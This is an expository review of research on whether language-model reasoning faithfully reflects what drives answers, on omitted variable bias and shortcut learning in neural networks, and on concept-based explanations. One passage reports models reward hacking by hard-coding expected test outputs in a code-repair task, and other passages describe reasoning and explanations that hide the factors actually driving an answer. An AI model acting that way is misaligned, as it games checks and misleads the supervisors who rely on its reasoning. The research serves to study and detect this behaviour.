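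Bao and colleagues had a related difficulty. When they shuffled the order of the steps or mixed up the names in a logic problem, the model typically disregarded the edited text and began a new line of reasoning. They therefore chose edits that the model did follow. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle also had no significant effect, so they negated the ones at the end. This makes the test sensitive, but it biases the results towards finding that reasoning matters. Because the model ignores shuffled reasoning but follows negated reasoning, it has no single causal structure for the test to find.

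Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern for position, with early errors carrying through 33.5 percent of the time and late ones 22.5 percent. The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different effects. Bao and colleagues edited part of the text and kept the rest, so an early edit could affect the answer only directly, not by changing later steps. Jia and Mu deleted the later steps and let the model rewrite them, so they measured the early step's total effect.

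### Information flow through the text

Some measures need no edits to the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, published in May 2026, ask three things of the reasoning $C$, given a prompt $P$ and an answer $A$:

- **Sufficiency.** The reasoning settles the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low. A separate model estimates this, to check that an outsider could infer the answer.
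- **Completeness.** Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity.** Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The measure of completeness, which is close to full mediation, blocks the answer's attention to the prompt and records how much the answer's probabilities change. The measure of necessity blocks the answer's attention to the reasoning instead. A second pair of measures uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning.

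To check the measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 percent. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure based on blocking attention ranked them in the wrong order. With only two models, a measure that ranked at random would be right half the time, so this is a weak test for the measures that passed.

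Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt also has a subtler flaw. The network attends to the prompt while processing the reasoning, so the activations at the reasoning positions can carry information about the prompt that the words do not express. This information still reaches the answer, and the method counts it as passing through the reasoning. Pasting the text into a different prompt, as Zaman and Srivastava did, is better here because the network has to compute those activations again from the words.

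Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent. That isn't quite true of sufficiency and completeness, since

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \le H(A \mid C)$$

If the reasoning completely determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect on the answer. A model could select B immediately, write some irrelevant steps, end with "so the answer is B" and then copy the B. Its reasoning would have perfect sufficiency and completeness, and would also meet the necessity condition, because changing the last line would change the answer.

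Their training experiments are more useful than the validation. In one version, they altered reinforcement learning so that only positions in the reasoning text contributed directly to changes in the weights. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on maths problems without hints later followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained one. But when it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90 percent of the time, while this became rarer in the normally trained model as training went on. In a code-repair task, several of these methods made it much more likely that a model's reasoning would show it was hard-coding the expected outputs. The models hard-coded outputs just as much, but a supervisor reading their reasoning would have had a better chance of catching it.

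### What the text means to the model

A model could open its reasoning with "Let me think" when it is going to choose A and "Let's see" when it is going to choose B, then write a sound argument for that option, even though its answer depends only on the opening words. The text would fully mediate the prompt's effect, even by the strict definition, because no change to the prompt would alter the answer while the text was held fixed. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the argument produced the answer. The sufficiency measure would not catch this mistake, because the outside model can infer the answer from the argument. Paraphrasing the text would reveal it, because the answer would then stop following the argument.

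The electrical path fails differently. The word "unobstructed" may well lead the model to "open", as it appears to, but the text omits the reason the model wrote "unobstructed". Mediation analysis can establish that the text affected the answer and that a hint affected the text, but only if the researcher already suspects the hint and can remove it.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, a paper from November 2026, come closer to comparing what a text claims with what the model does. They work out which earlier steps are enough to justify each later step and the answer, and then measure how far the model's predictions depend on those steps and how far on others. For a question $q$, steps $A_1, \dots, A_n$, an answer $Y$ and the set $\sigma$ of steps that justify it, the dependence splits into

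$$I(Y; A_{1:n} \mid q) = I(Y; \sigma \mid q) + I(Y; A_{1:n} \setminus \sigma \mid q, \sigma)$$

The last term is dependence that the stated argument doesn't account for. In the imaginary model, all of the dependence would come from the opening words, which don't justify the answer. In maths and multi-step question answering, Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers when more of the dependence was unexplained. The unexplained share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

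Every term in the formula takes the question as given, including any hint in it, so the reasoning about the electrical path could score well. The word "unobstructed" loosely supports "open", the model relies on it, and the formula does not account for the metadata that led the model to write it.

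## Omitted variables in training data

A variable missing from the training data may still have shaped a model's weights, but its effect is harder to detect than that of a hint in the prompt. A researcher who suspects that a hint changed the model's answer can remove it and run the model again. This test doesn't work for the missing variable, because it is not in the input and has no component of its own in the model.

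In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is correlated with sex for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan. If the network doesn't receive sex as a separate input, it learns to give every male-looking brain a higher score, even one with no changes related to alcohol misuse.

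This is omitted variable bias, in a trained network instead of a regression. Let $X$ be the network's input, $Z$ the covariates and $Y$ the outcome, and suppose the effects of input and covariates add:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] = \beta_0 + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)$$

Here $f_X$ is what the input contributes once the covariates are known. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the best predictor (in squared error) that uses only $X$ is, apart from the constant,

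$$g^*(X) = f_X(X) + \mathbb{E}[f_Z(Z) \mid X]$$

The last term is the bias, which is the part of the covariates' own contribution to the outcome that can be predicted from the input. More training data doesn't remove it, because $g^*$ is the best possible prediction from $X$ alone.

### A slope of 2 instead of 1

Take $Y = X + 2Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. For a given $X$, the average of $Z$ is $0.5X$, so

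$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = X + 2 \times 0.5X = 2X$$

A model that receives only $X$ learns a slope of 2, although the true slope is 1. The bias is the coefficient of the omitted variable $Z$ (2) times the slope of $Z$ on $X$ (0.5), as in any linear regression.

The biased model predicts better on data similar to the training data. The table gives the average squared error of each slope under the training correlation and two other correlations.

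| Correlation of $X$ and $Z$ | Predicting $2X$ | Predicting $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (as in training) | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 4 |

### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers call the pattern in the table shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one of its examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

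Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that shortcut learning is omitted variable bias. The hospital case fits well, with the hospital as $Z$ and its pneumonia rate as $f_Z$. Equating the two is useful in practice because statisticians have long corrected omitted variable bias by including the covariate in the model.

Some shortcuts arise even when no relevant variable is omitted. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built data in which one input feature determined the label perfectly. A shortcut feature, with ten times the scale, agreed with the label in 90 percent of training cases and 10 percent of test cases. The shortcut added no information once the perfect feature was known, so the bias term in the theorem is zero. Yet a linear model that classified all 1,000 training examples correctly scored below 40 percent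 on the test.

The theorem describes the best predictor, but ordinary training didn't find it. Gradient descent on such data favours small weights that still classify every example by a safe margin. Even a small weight on a large-scale feature has a large effect on the output, and the model memorised the exceptions from random noise in the other inputs. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that this preference for margins isn't the only cause in linear networks. Features shared by the largest clusters of training examples are also learned faster and keep more influence afterwards, even when the margin is controlled for. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise found that standard vision models rely on such features more than the statistics of the data justify.

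Whether shortcut learning is the same thing as omitted variable bias depends partly on how shortcut learning is defined. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the spurious feature to carry information about the outcome that the core feature lacks during training. Puli and colleagues' example doesn't meet that definition, but it does meet the broader one used by Geirhos and colleagues, under which omitted variable bias is one of several causes of shortcut learning.

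### Subtracting the covariate afterwards

Many methods for removing a covariate's influence aim to make the predictions unrelated to it. To see what this does, suppose that $Z$ causes $X$, as a person's age affects their brain. The covariate is now the treatment and the network's input is the mediator. Pfeuffer and colleagues split the input's effect into a part that $Z$ predicts and a remainder:

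$$f_X^{\text{me}}(Z) = \mathbb{E}[f_X(X) \mid Z], \qquad f_X^{\text{re}}(X, Z) = f_X(X) - f_X^{\text{me}}(Z)$$

In the example, the true input effect $X$ consists of a mediated part, $0.5Z$, and a residual, $X - 0.5Z$. The total effect of $Z$ is $2.5Z$, of which $2Z$ is direct.

One common method trains the network without the covariate and then subtracts whatever $Z$ predicts of its output. The biased prediction is $2X$, and its average for a given $Z$ is $Z$, so this leaves

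$$2X - Z = 2\,(X - 0.5Z)$$

That is twice the correct residual. But it is uncorrelated with $Z$, so an auditor who checked the corrected predictions for any remaining correlation with the covariate would find none.

Adversarial training applies the constraint earlier, by penalising the network during training whenever a second model can recover $Z$ from its output. This avoids the doubling but can destroy the signal. In the example, every non-constant function of $X$ carries some information about $Z$, so a network that fully satisfies the constraint must give everyone the same prediction. An image has many more dimensions, some of which may be unrelated to the covariate, so less of the signal is usually lost.

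Both methods recover the correct residual when the input reveals the covariate exactly, as with a pen mark in a photograph of a skin lesion. They are biased in general for covariates that are only partly visible in the input, such as age and sex in brain scans.

Even the correct residual may be the wrong quantity to use. Age-related changes in the brain may affect the risk of disease, and a doctor would want a prediction to reflect them. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, removing all information about age also removes clinically meaningful variation. But the residual could be exactly right for a lender who must not let an applicant's sex affect a decision by any route.

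### Refitting the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues' remedy keeps most of an ordinary network and replaces only its last layer, which is a weighted sum of learned features.

1. Train the network on one part of the data, without the covariates. Discard the last layer and keep the features $\phi(X)$.
2. On a separate part of the data, fit a new last layer that predicts the outcome from the features and the covariates together. A ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared feature weights, keeps those weights small.
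3. Exchange the roles of the parts, repeat, and average the resulting models, so that every case helps to train both stages.
4. To predict for a new person without using their covariates, average the model's predictions over the covariate values in the training data.

For a numerical outcome, the new feature weights are

$$\hat\beta_X = (\Phi^\top M_Z \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top M_Z\, y$$

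where $\Phi$ holds the features of every case (minus their averages), $y$ the outcomes (minus theirs), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix $M_Z$ removes whatever the covariates predict. In the example, it turns $X$ into $X - 0.5Z$, and it turns $Y$ into $X + 2Z - 2.5Z$, which is also $X - 0.5Z$. The slope of one on the other is 1, as it should be. An analyst who wants only the residual can then subtract what $Z$ predicts from this corrected effect, and gets $X - 0.5Z$ instead of twice that.

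The separate data matter because a large network can fit its own training cases almost perfectly, including the part of each outcome that comes from the covariate. On those cases, the covariate would explain little beyond what the features already explain. The ridge penalty is needed because there may be more features than cases, and the brain-scan experiment had 2,048 features.

The refit can use only features that the network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the pneumonia model made its predictions without learning much about pneumonia. Adding the hospital as an input to the last layer of such a network would remove the shortcut, but the remaining features might contain little information about pneumonia.

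### When the input gives the covariate away

If $X$ and $Z$ are strongly related, a model can predict well and still divide the credit between them wrongly. Let $\rho$ be the largest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the covariates. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that, for $\rho$ below 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_X - f_X)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z])^2\big]$$

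The left side is the error in the estimated input effect, and the expectation on the right is the error of the whole prediction, not counting noise in the outcome.

For jointly normal variables, $\rho$ is the size of the ordinary correlation. A model reaches the bound if its slope on $X$ is too high by 1 and its slope on $Z$ is too low by $\rho$. Its input effect is then wrong by $X$, with a mean square of 1, but its prediction is wrong only by $X - \rho Z$, with a mean square of $1 - \rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared prediction error is 0.75, which would show up in a validation test. At 0.99 it is only 0.02, so a model can predict almost perfectly and still have an input slope of 2 where the true slope is 1.

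When the input determines the covariate exactly, $\rho$ is 1 and no amount of data can separate their direct effects. The metal token comes close to this case, as does Puli and colleagues' example, in which the shortcut is one of the inputs. Refitting with the covariate therefore works worst when the network can most easily extract the shortcut from the input, although the residual effect can still be estimated in that case.

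### Simulated images

Pfeuffer and colleagues checked the method against known effects by generating images of 20 by 60 pixels with three patches of varying brightness. Half the brightness of patches A and B came from the covariate and half from random variation. Patch C was entirely random. The outcome depended on patches B and C, the covariate and noise. The last two columns give the weights that the theorem predicts, under a linear approximation, for a network trained without the covariate.

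| Patch | Related to covariate | True effect | Weight if covariate's effect is 1 | Weight if covariate's effect is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| C | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The experiments used 50 simulated data sets for each setting, with sample sizes from 400 to 25,600. Networks trained without the covariate had a bias that did not shrink with more data and was larger when the covariate's effect was stronger. With the refit, the error kept falling as the sample size grew, regardless of the strength of the covariate's effect. It also fell faster than with the competing methods, including one that fit the network and the covariate's effect together from the start. Controlling for more covariates slowed the improvement. When the covariate could be read perfectly from patch A, the estimate of the direct effect never converged.

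Two further simulations are more worrying for practice. When the covariate's effect followed a sine wave but the last layer allowed only a straight line, the bias in the image effect grew with the amount of data, because the network got better at using the image to predict the part of the covariate's effect that the line missed. Replacing the line with a flexible curve solved this problem. There is no such fix when the covariate is recorded with error. In the example with slopes 1 and 2, if the analyst has only $Z$ plus independent noise of variance 1, controlling for this noisy record gives a slope on $X$ of about 1.57. This removes less than half of the bias, however large the sample.

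All these results also assume that the effects of the input and covariates add. If the true relationship were $Y = XZ$, with the same correlation of 0.5, fitting the additive model would give an input effect of $0.4(X^2 - 1)$, even though raising $X$ has no effect when averaged over everyone's $Z$.

### Brain scans

The test on real images used scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 14,617 people for training and 4,505 for testing. The task was to identify heavy drinkers. Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled the training data so that heavy drinking was strongly related to sex (the signal) and, in one version, also to age (the confounder). In the test data, age was unrelated to drinking.

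The table shows the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random heavy drinker above a random person who isn't one. Guessing gives 0.5. If a method's prediction depends on age, the AUC is for its predictions averaged over ages, as in step 4.

| Method | Trained with age balanced | Trained with age confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.702 | 0.614 |
| Age as an extra input, trained jointly | 0.708 | 0.612 |
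| Age subtracted from the prediction afterwards | 0.702 | 0.614 |
| Age erased from the last-layer features | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| Last layer refitted on age-balanced groups | 0.645 | 0.672 |
| Refit with age, same data for both stages | 0.691 | 0.635 |
| Refit with age, separate halves | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| Refit with age, three parts in rotation | 0.710 | 0.686 |

Confounding reduced the ordinary network's performance by 0.088, and the full method recovered about four fifths of that loss. It needed separate data to do this, since refitting on the same data recovered only a quarter.

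The comparison with other methods is less clear. Subtracting age gets the same score as the ordinary network because averaging over ages afterwards cannot change how the scans rank. Without the averaging, subtracting age scored 0.631. Refitting on age-balanced groups used a single network trained on half the data, so the fair comparison is with the refit that used separate halves, which scored slightly lower (0.666 against 0.672). Most of the full method's lead over balancing therefore seems to come from rotating the data and averaging several networks. The better reason to prefer control variables is that balancing requires dividing age into bands, which becomes impractical with several continuous covariates.

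The experiment also provides little evidence about alcohol. Its signal was sex, so a network did well by recognising male brains, which is the shortcut in Pfeuffer and colleagues' opening example. That is acceptable when testing whether the method removes one influence and keeps another, but a medical study would have to control for sex too.

### Covariates that nobody recorded

The refit requires a record of the covariate. Hospitals routinely store age, sex and scanner type, but not everything that might matter. If a variable wasn't recorded, an analyst can still bound the bias from omitting it. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the classical formula for this bias from linear regression to flexible machine-learned models. They compare a "short" regression that leaves out the variable with a "long" one that includes it. In the simplest case, where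 the variable of interest has a constant slope, the bias is at most the quantity in Zhang and Ding's formula, with $X$ in place of the mediator and no treatment to adjust for. In the example, $Z$ explains a quarter of the variation in $X$ and all the variation in $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. The ratio of standard deviations is $\sqrt3$, so the bound is 1, which equals the true bias. An analyst who believed that nothing unrecorded could explain more than a tenth of the variation in $X$ would get a bound of 0.58 and put the slope between 1.42 and 2.58, a range that excludes the correct value of 1. The formula bounds the bias in a single number, such as an average effect, and doesn't identify which parts of an image carry the bias.

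Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same theory to text. A variable may be missing because it lies outside the text, such as a writer's intention, or because the model's numerical representation of the text loses it. They tested GPT-4.1 on competition maths problems and altered versions of them. A standard correction for observable differences predicted a higher score on the altered problems than the model achieved. They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst-case bound matched the actual score. The strength required was much larger for problems with changed logic than for those with changed surface details. This is plausible, but the procedure attributes the whole shortfall to omitted variables, and GPT-4.1 had probably seen the original problems in training, which could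 also explain some of it.

In *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders*, Fang and Liang (2026) try to reconstruct the missing variable, as Cheng and colleagues did, but they use only the treatment and the outcome. Their proof that the resulting causal estimate is unique holds only within an assumed class of sparse networks. Some such assumption is unavoidable, as the running example shows. The records of $X$ and $Y$ alone look exactly as they would if $Z$ did not exist and $Y$ were $2X$ plus independent noise with a variance of 3.

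### Looking for the covariate inside the network

The same fact limits what anyone can learn by examining the trained network. A network trained on data from $Y = X + 2Z$ with $Z$ omitted learns the same function as one trained on data from $Y = 2X$ plus noise, because the two datasets are indistinguishable. No attribution map, patching experiment or mediation analysis of the weights can show that the slope of 2 is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

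The effects in the biased network can be measured, but they differ from the effects in the world. The table again assumes that $Z$ causes $X$.

| Change | Effect on the real outcome | Effect on the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $X$ by 1, hold $Z$ fixed | 1 | 2 |
| Raise $Z$ by 1, hold $X$ fixed | 2 | 0 |
| Raise $Z$ by 1, let $X$ respond | 2.5 | 1 |

If an analyst took the covariate as the treatment, the input as the mediator and the prediction as the outcome, they would find that the input fully mediates the covariate's effect. The architecture guarantees this result, as it does for a concept bottleneck. But four fifths of the covariate's effect on the real outcome is direct.

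A mediation analysis of the network's components might reveal more. Suppose one hidden unit computes $0.5X$, the best guess at $Z$, and the output adds twice that to $X$. Patching this unit would show that it carries half of the total effect of $X$, and a researcher with records of $Z$ could see that the unit correlates with $Z$. But another network could compute $2X$ in one step, without such a unit. A covariate that a researcher can read from a late layer may also not affect the prediction, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes for concepts in general.

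An attribution map, which shades the parts of an image that most affect the output, can help reveal a shortcut that has its own location in the image. It should highlight the metal token and, in the simulation, patch A, which has no effect on the outcome. The map would also correctly highlight patch B, but it would not show that the network gives this patch 3.67 times its proper weight when the covariate effect is 4.

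*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) contains a real case of this ambiguity. A network that identified children's sex from brain scans relied partly on the cerebellum, the region most affected by pubertal development, which was the confounder. A network corrected for pubertal development no longer used the cerebellum and was slightly less accurate. The shift away from the cerebellum is evidence that the correction worked, but the cerebellum is also thought to contribute to real sex differences at that age, so the correction may have removed a genuine effect along with the spurious one.

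Even when $Z$ is recorded, the meaning of the corrected slope depends on the direction of causation. If $X$ causes $Z$ instead, then $Z$ is a mediator, the total effect of $X$ is 2, and the "biased" network has learned it correctly. Controlling for $Z$ would give the direct effect of 1. In brain imaging, age can't be a mediator, but smoking might be, since a difference in the brain could well affect whether a person smokes. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the appearance of the scan, so "the effect of the image" refers only to prediction. Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore call their definitions purely statistical and leave assumptions about causal direction and unmeasured confounders to the analyst.

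If the covariate was recorded, a simple check is to compare it with the network's errors on new cases. This requires no access to the network's interior. In the example, the error is $Y - 2X = 2Z - X$, which averages $1.5Z$ among people with the same $Z$. The average would be zero if $Z$ had no influence beyond what $X$ already conveys. The check fails when the input reveals the covariate completely. A network that identifies the hospital from a metal token, and has learned each hospital's pneumonia rate, makes errors that average zero at every hospital in its training data.

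## Unmeasured concepts in explanations of a prediction

An explanation that uses a list of concepts can go wrong in the same way as a network trained without a relevant covariate. Here, the analyst's list omits the variable, but the network's input contains it, so the network can use it.

Suppose a network scores bird photographs for how likely they are to show a seabird. It adds 0.3 if the bird has long wings and 0.7 if there is water in the background. The analyst has the scores and a record of which birds have long wings, but nobody recorded the water. Half the photographs show water. Long-winged birds appear in 80 percent of those and in 20 percent of the rest, so the average scores are

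$$\text{long wings: } 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86, \qquad \text{short wings: } 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$$

The analyst would estimate the effect of long wings as 0.72, when the true effect is 0.3. The other 0.42 is omitted variable bias, and the analyst would estimate an effect of 0.42 even if wings had no effect on the network's output.

### A causal graph that allows for missing concepts

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) start from a table in which each row gives the listed concepts for one image and the network's prediction. They learn a causal graph from this table that may include unmeasured common causes. The method needs no access to the network itself, so an outsider could use it to audit a proprietary system.

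Their search algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), begins with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are statistically independent given some set of the others, then works out directions from the pattern of deletions. The researchers add only one piece of knowledge, that the prediction cannot cause a concept. Four results are possible for a concept $Z$ and the prediction $\hat Y$:

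| Edge | Is $Z$ a cause of the prediction? | Is there an unmeasured common cause? |
|---|---|---|
| $Z \to \hat Y$ | Yes | Not always ruled out |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat Y$ | No | Yes |
| $Z \circ\!\!\to \hat Y$ | Possibly | Possibly (at least one of the two holds) |
| No edge | Not directly, though it may act through another listed concept | No sign of one |

These readings hold for large samples and assume faithfulness (no effects that cancel exactly).

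To illustrate the method, Sani and colleagues generated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a response more likely. Rectangles did not affect the response, but circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, so rectangles and the response tended to occur together. A network trained on 5,000 images predicted the response with 81 percent accuracy. The researchers then left circles off the concept list.

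FCI reported vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and put a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction. It could infer the two-headed arrow because of the horizontal bars. Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would too. But among images with the same vertical bars, horizontal bars are not associated with the prediction. Rectangles therefore aren't a cause, and since they are still associated with the prediction, something unlisted must link the two.

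This reasoning fails if horizontal bars are not on the list. The remaining three variables all depend on one another, so FCI cannot delete any links and labels rectangles a "possible cause". Similarly, if the table in the bird example contained only wings and scores, the method would correctly label long wings a possible cause, but it could not show how much of the effect attributed to them was due to something else.

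The first test on real data used 3,538 bird photographs in nine broad groups, with 26 annotated attributes. The network classified 87 percent of the test images correctly. Across 50 resampled data sets, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. A heat map of important pixels could not have separated wing shape from wing pattern, because both are in the same part of the image.

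The second test used 239 chest X-rays and a network that detected pneumonia with about 75 percent accuracy. FCI selected three of seven findings: infiltration, effusion and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant, but the way they chose the images weakens the result. They used healthy comparison images whose reports listed no findings, and they took the seven findings from the same reports, so every comparison image scored zero on all seven. Any finding that was common among the pneumonia images would therefore predict the diagnosis, and nodules may have seemed irrelevant only because they were rare.

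Nobody knows the true graph for either network. Sani and colleagues suggest checking such results by generating realistic images with one concept changed.

### Two-stage regression

A related problem arises when an unmeasured factor affects both the image and its annotations. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) describes a photograph of a Pelagic cormorant whose back and tail an annotator marked as definitely green, probably because of the colours and reflections in the picture. A network trained on such annotations may learn to report a green back when it detects green surroundings. For 112 of the 312 concepts in a standard bird dataset, the image predicted the annotation better than the species did, which could be due to such confounding or to noise.

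Their remedy comes from instrumental variables. Suppose doctors encourage a random half of patients to take aspirin. Encouragement affects aspirin use but is unrelated to how ill the patients are. An analyst can predict each patient's aspirin use from encouragement alone, then relate recovery to the predicted use. Severity of illness no longer distorts the comparison, provided that encouragement affects recovery only through aspirin.

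For birds, the instrument is the species label $y$. In the causal graph, species affects the true concepts $d$, and these affect the image $x$. A confounder $u$ affects both the image and the recorded concepts $c$. Species also has a direct arrow to the image, which represents whatever the concept list leaves out:

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d, \qquad c = d + h(u), \qquad x = f_2(u, d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x$$

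If $u$ is independent of species, averaging the recorded concepts within a species leaves $f_1(y)$ plus a constant, and the confounder drops out. The procedure has three main steps:

1. Replace each bird's recorded concepts with the averages for its species.
2. Train a network to predict those averages from the image.
3. Train a second model to predict the species from the predicted averages.

For the cormorant, the recorded value of 1 for a green back becomes a predicted 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12.

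In simulations with 100-dimensional labels, concepts and images, the bias of the ordinary method did not shrink as the data grew. The two-stage method came closer to the true concepts, but it recovered them fully only when the confounder and the labels acted along orthogonal directions. The label had no direct effect on the simulated images, so these experiments did not test how the method performs when the concept list is incomplete.

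On the bird photographs, the correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3 percent of images, up from 39.5 percent. The correlation between the concepts predicted from the image and those predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. Both gains are partly due to the method's design, because the 312 species averages effectively identify the species, so training on them also trains the network to recognise species. In a more independent test, which removed the lowest-ranked concepts and retrained the final model, the two-stage version kept a larger share of its starting accuracy.

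The averaging also discards real differences within a species. If a bird lacks its species' usual red breast, the training target still labels its breast as mostly red.

The method would not help much with the seabird photographs. Water appears more often with some species than others, so it is not independent of the instrument. Species also affects the picture through the water, whereas a valid instrument would affect it only through the wings. Bahadori and Heckerman handle that second route by letting the concepts explain as much as they can and assigning only the remainder to the direct path. Here, that would repeat the original mistake of crediting wings with everything about the water that wings can predict.

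One proposal is to train an unrestricted network on what the concept model fails to predict, and to use the gain in accuracy to measure how incomplete the list of concepts is.

### The Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, address missing concepts directly with the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer. They assume that a model's output is a weighted sum of all the relevant concepts, of which the analyst has recorded only some. To make up for the others, they take the model's last internal representation of each text, $H$, and remove everything that the listed concepts $C$ can predict:

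$$C_{\text{pseudo}} = (I - P)H, \qquad P = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

The columns that remain, called pseudo-concepts, are uncorrelated with the listed concepts. A linear regression then predicts the model's output from both.

Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. Human editors had rewritten many of the reviews to change one of these concepts, so the true change in a model's output is approximately known. Gao and Chen hid one or two of the four concepts. The table shows the average error with two hidden. The number before the slash is the distance between the estimated and true changes in output, and the number after it is the difference in their direction. Lower is better for both.

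| Model explained | Listed concepts only (S-Learner) | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.29 / 0.64 | 1.01 / 0.60 | 1.02 / 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 1.30 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.50 |

MCCE clearly beats the regression that uses only the listed concepts. It roughly ties with the Causal Proxy Model on distance and does better on direction, even though that method trains on the human-edited reviews, which MCCE doesn't need.

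Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from missing concepts. The algebra gives a reason for doubt, because adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the listed concepts does not change their coefficients in a least-squares regression. Suppose the internal representation of the bird photographs records the water. With $W$ for wings and $B$ for water, the pseudo-concept is $B - 0.6W$, apart from a constant, and the network's score becomes

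$$0.3W + 0.7B = 0.72W + 0.7\,(B - 0.6W)$$

The regression now fits perfectly, and wings still get 0.72.

The errors can fall anyway because both methods estimate the effect on a single case by predicting the output after the change and subtracting the model's actual output before it. For a short-winged bird without water, the actual score is 0. The regression on wings alone predicts 0.86 for long wings, so the estimated effect is 0.86. For a short-winged bird with water, the estimate is $0.86 - 0.7 = 0.16$. With the pseudo-concept held fixed, the estimate is 0.72 for both birds. The average error over all short-winged birds falls from about 0.48 to 0.42 because the regression that includes the pseudo-concept fits each photograph better, even though it still attributes some of the water's effect to wings.

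Gao and Chen's formula could also mean that the pseudo-concept is recalculated after the change. That would give the correct 0.3 here, but only because the representation in this example is assumed to contain no information about wings. The coefficients they offer as an overall summary of the model would be 0.72 under either reading.

### Changing the input

If someone could lengthen the wings in a photograph without changing the background, the change in the score would correctly measure the wings' effect. The score would rise by 0.3 regardless of what else the network used. Several recent methods generate such edited inputs.

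In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and then edit them one at a time. They compared each concept's effect on a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers (measured as a divergence between answer probabilities), and their tasks had an effect of 0.03. The explanations always mentioned the tasks and never the wealth.

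This shows that the model's explanation left out wealth, but the method could measure wealth's effect only because GPT-4o had put it on the researchers' list. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses "hidden" only for listed concepts that are missing from the explanation. It counts 12 hidden concepts for Qwen3.5-27B, and 6 with its proposed method.

Edits can also change more than they should. When Matton and colleagues' editor swapped the races of a Black man and a White woman, it also swapped their sexes. If sex had been missing from the list of concepts, any effect of sex on the answer would have counted as an effect of race.

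In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers of celebrity photographs by generating versions of the photographs with changes such as added glasses or grey hair. Their framework includes unlisted factors but assumes that these are independent of the listed concepts. Water and long wings would violate that assumption if they tended to appear together and only one of them was listed. A generator trained on photographs in which grey hair usually appears with wrinkles might also add wrinkles when it is meant to add only grey hair.

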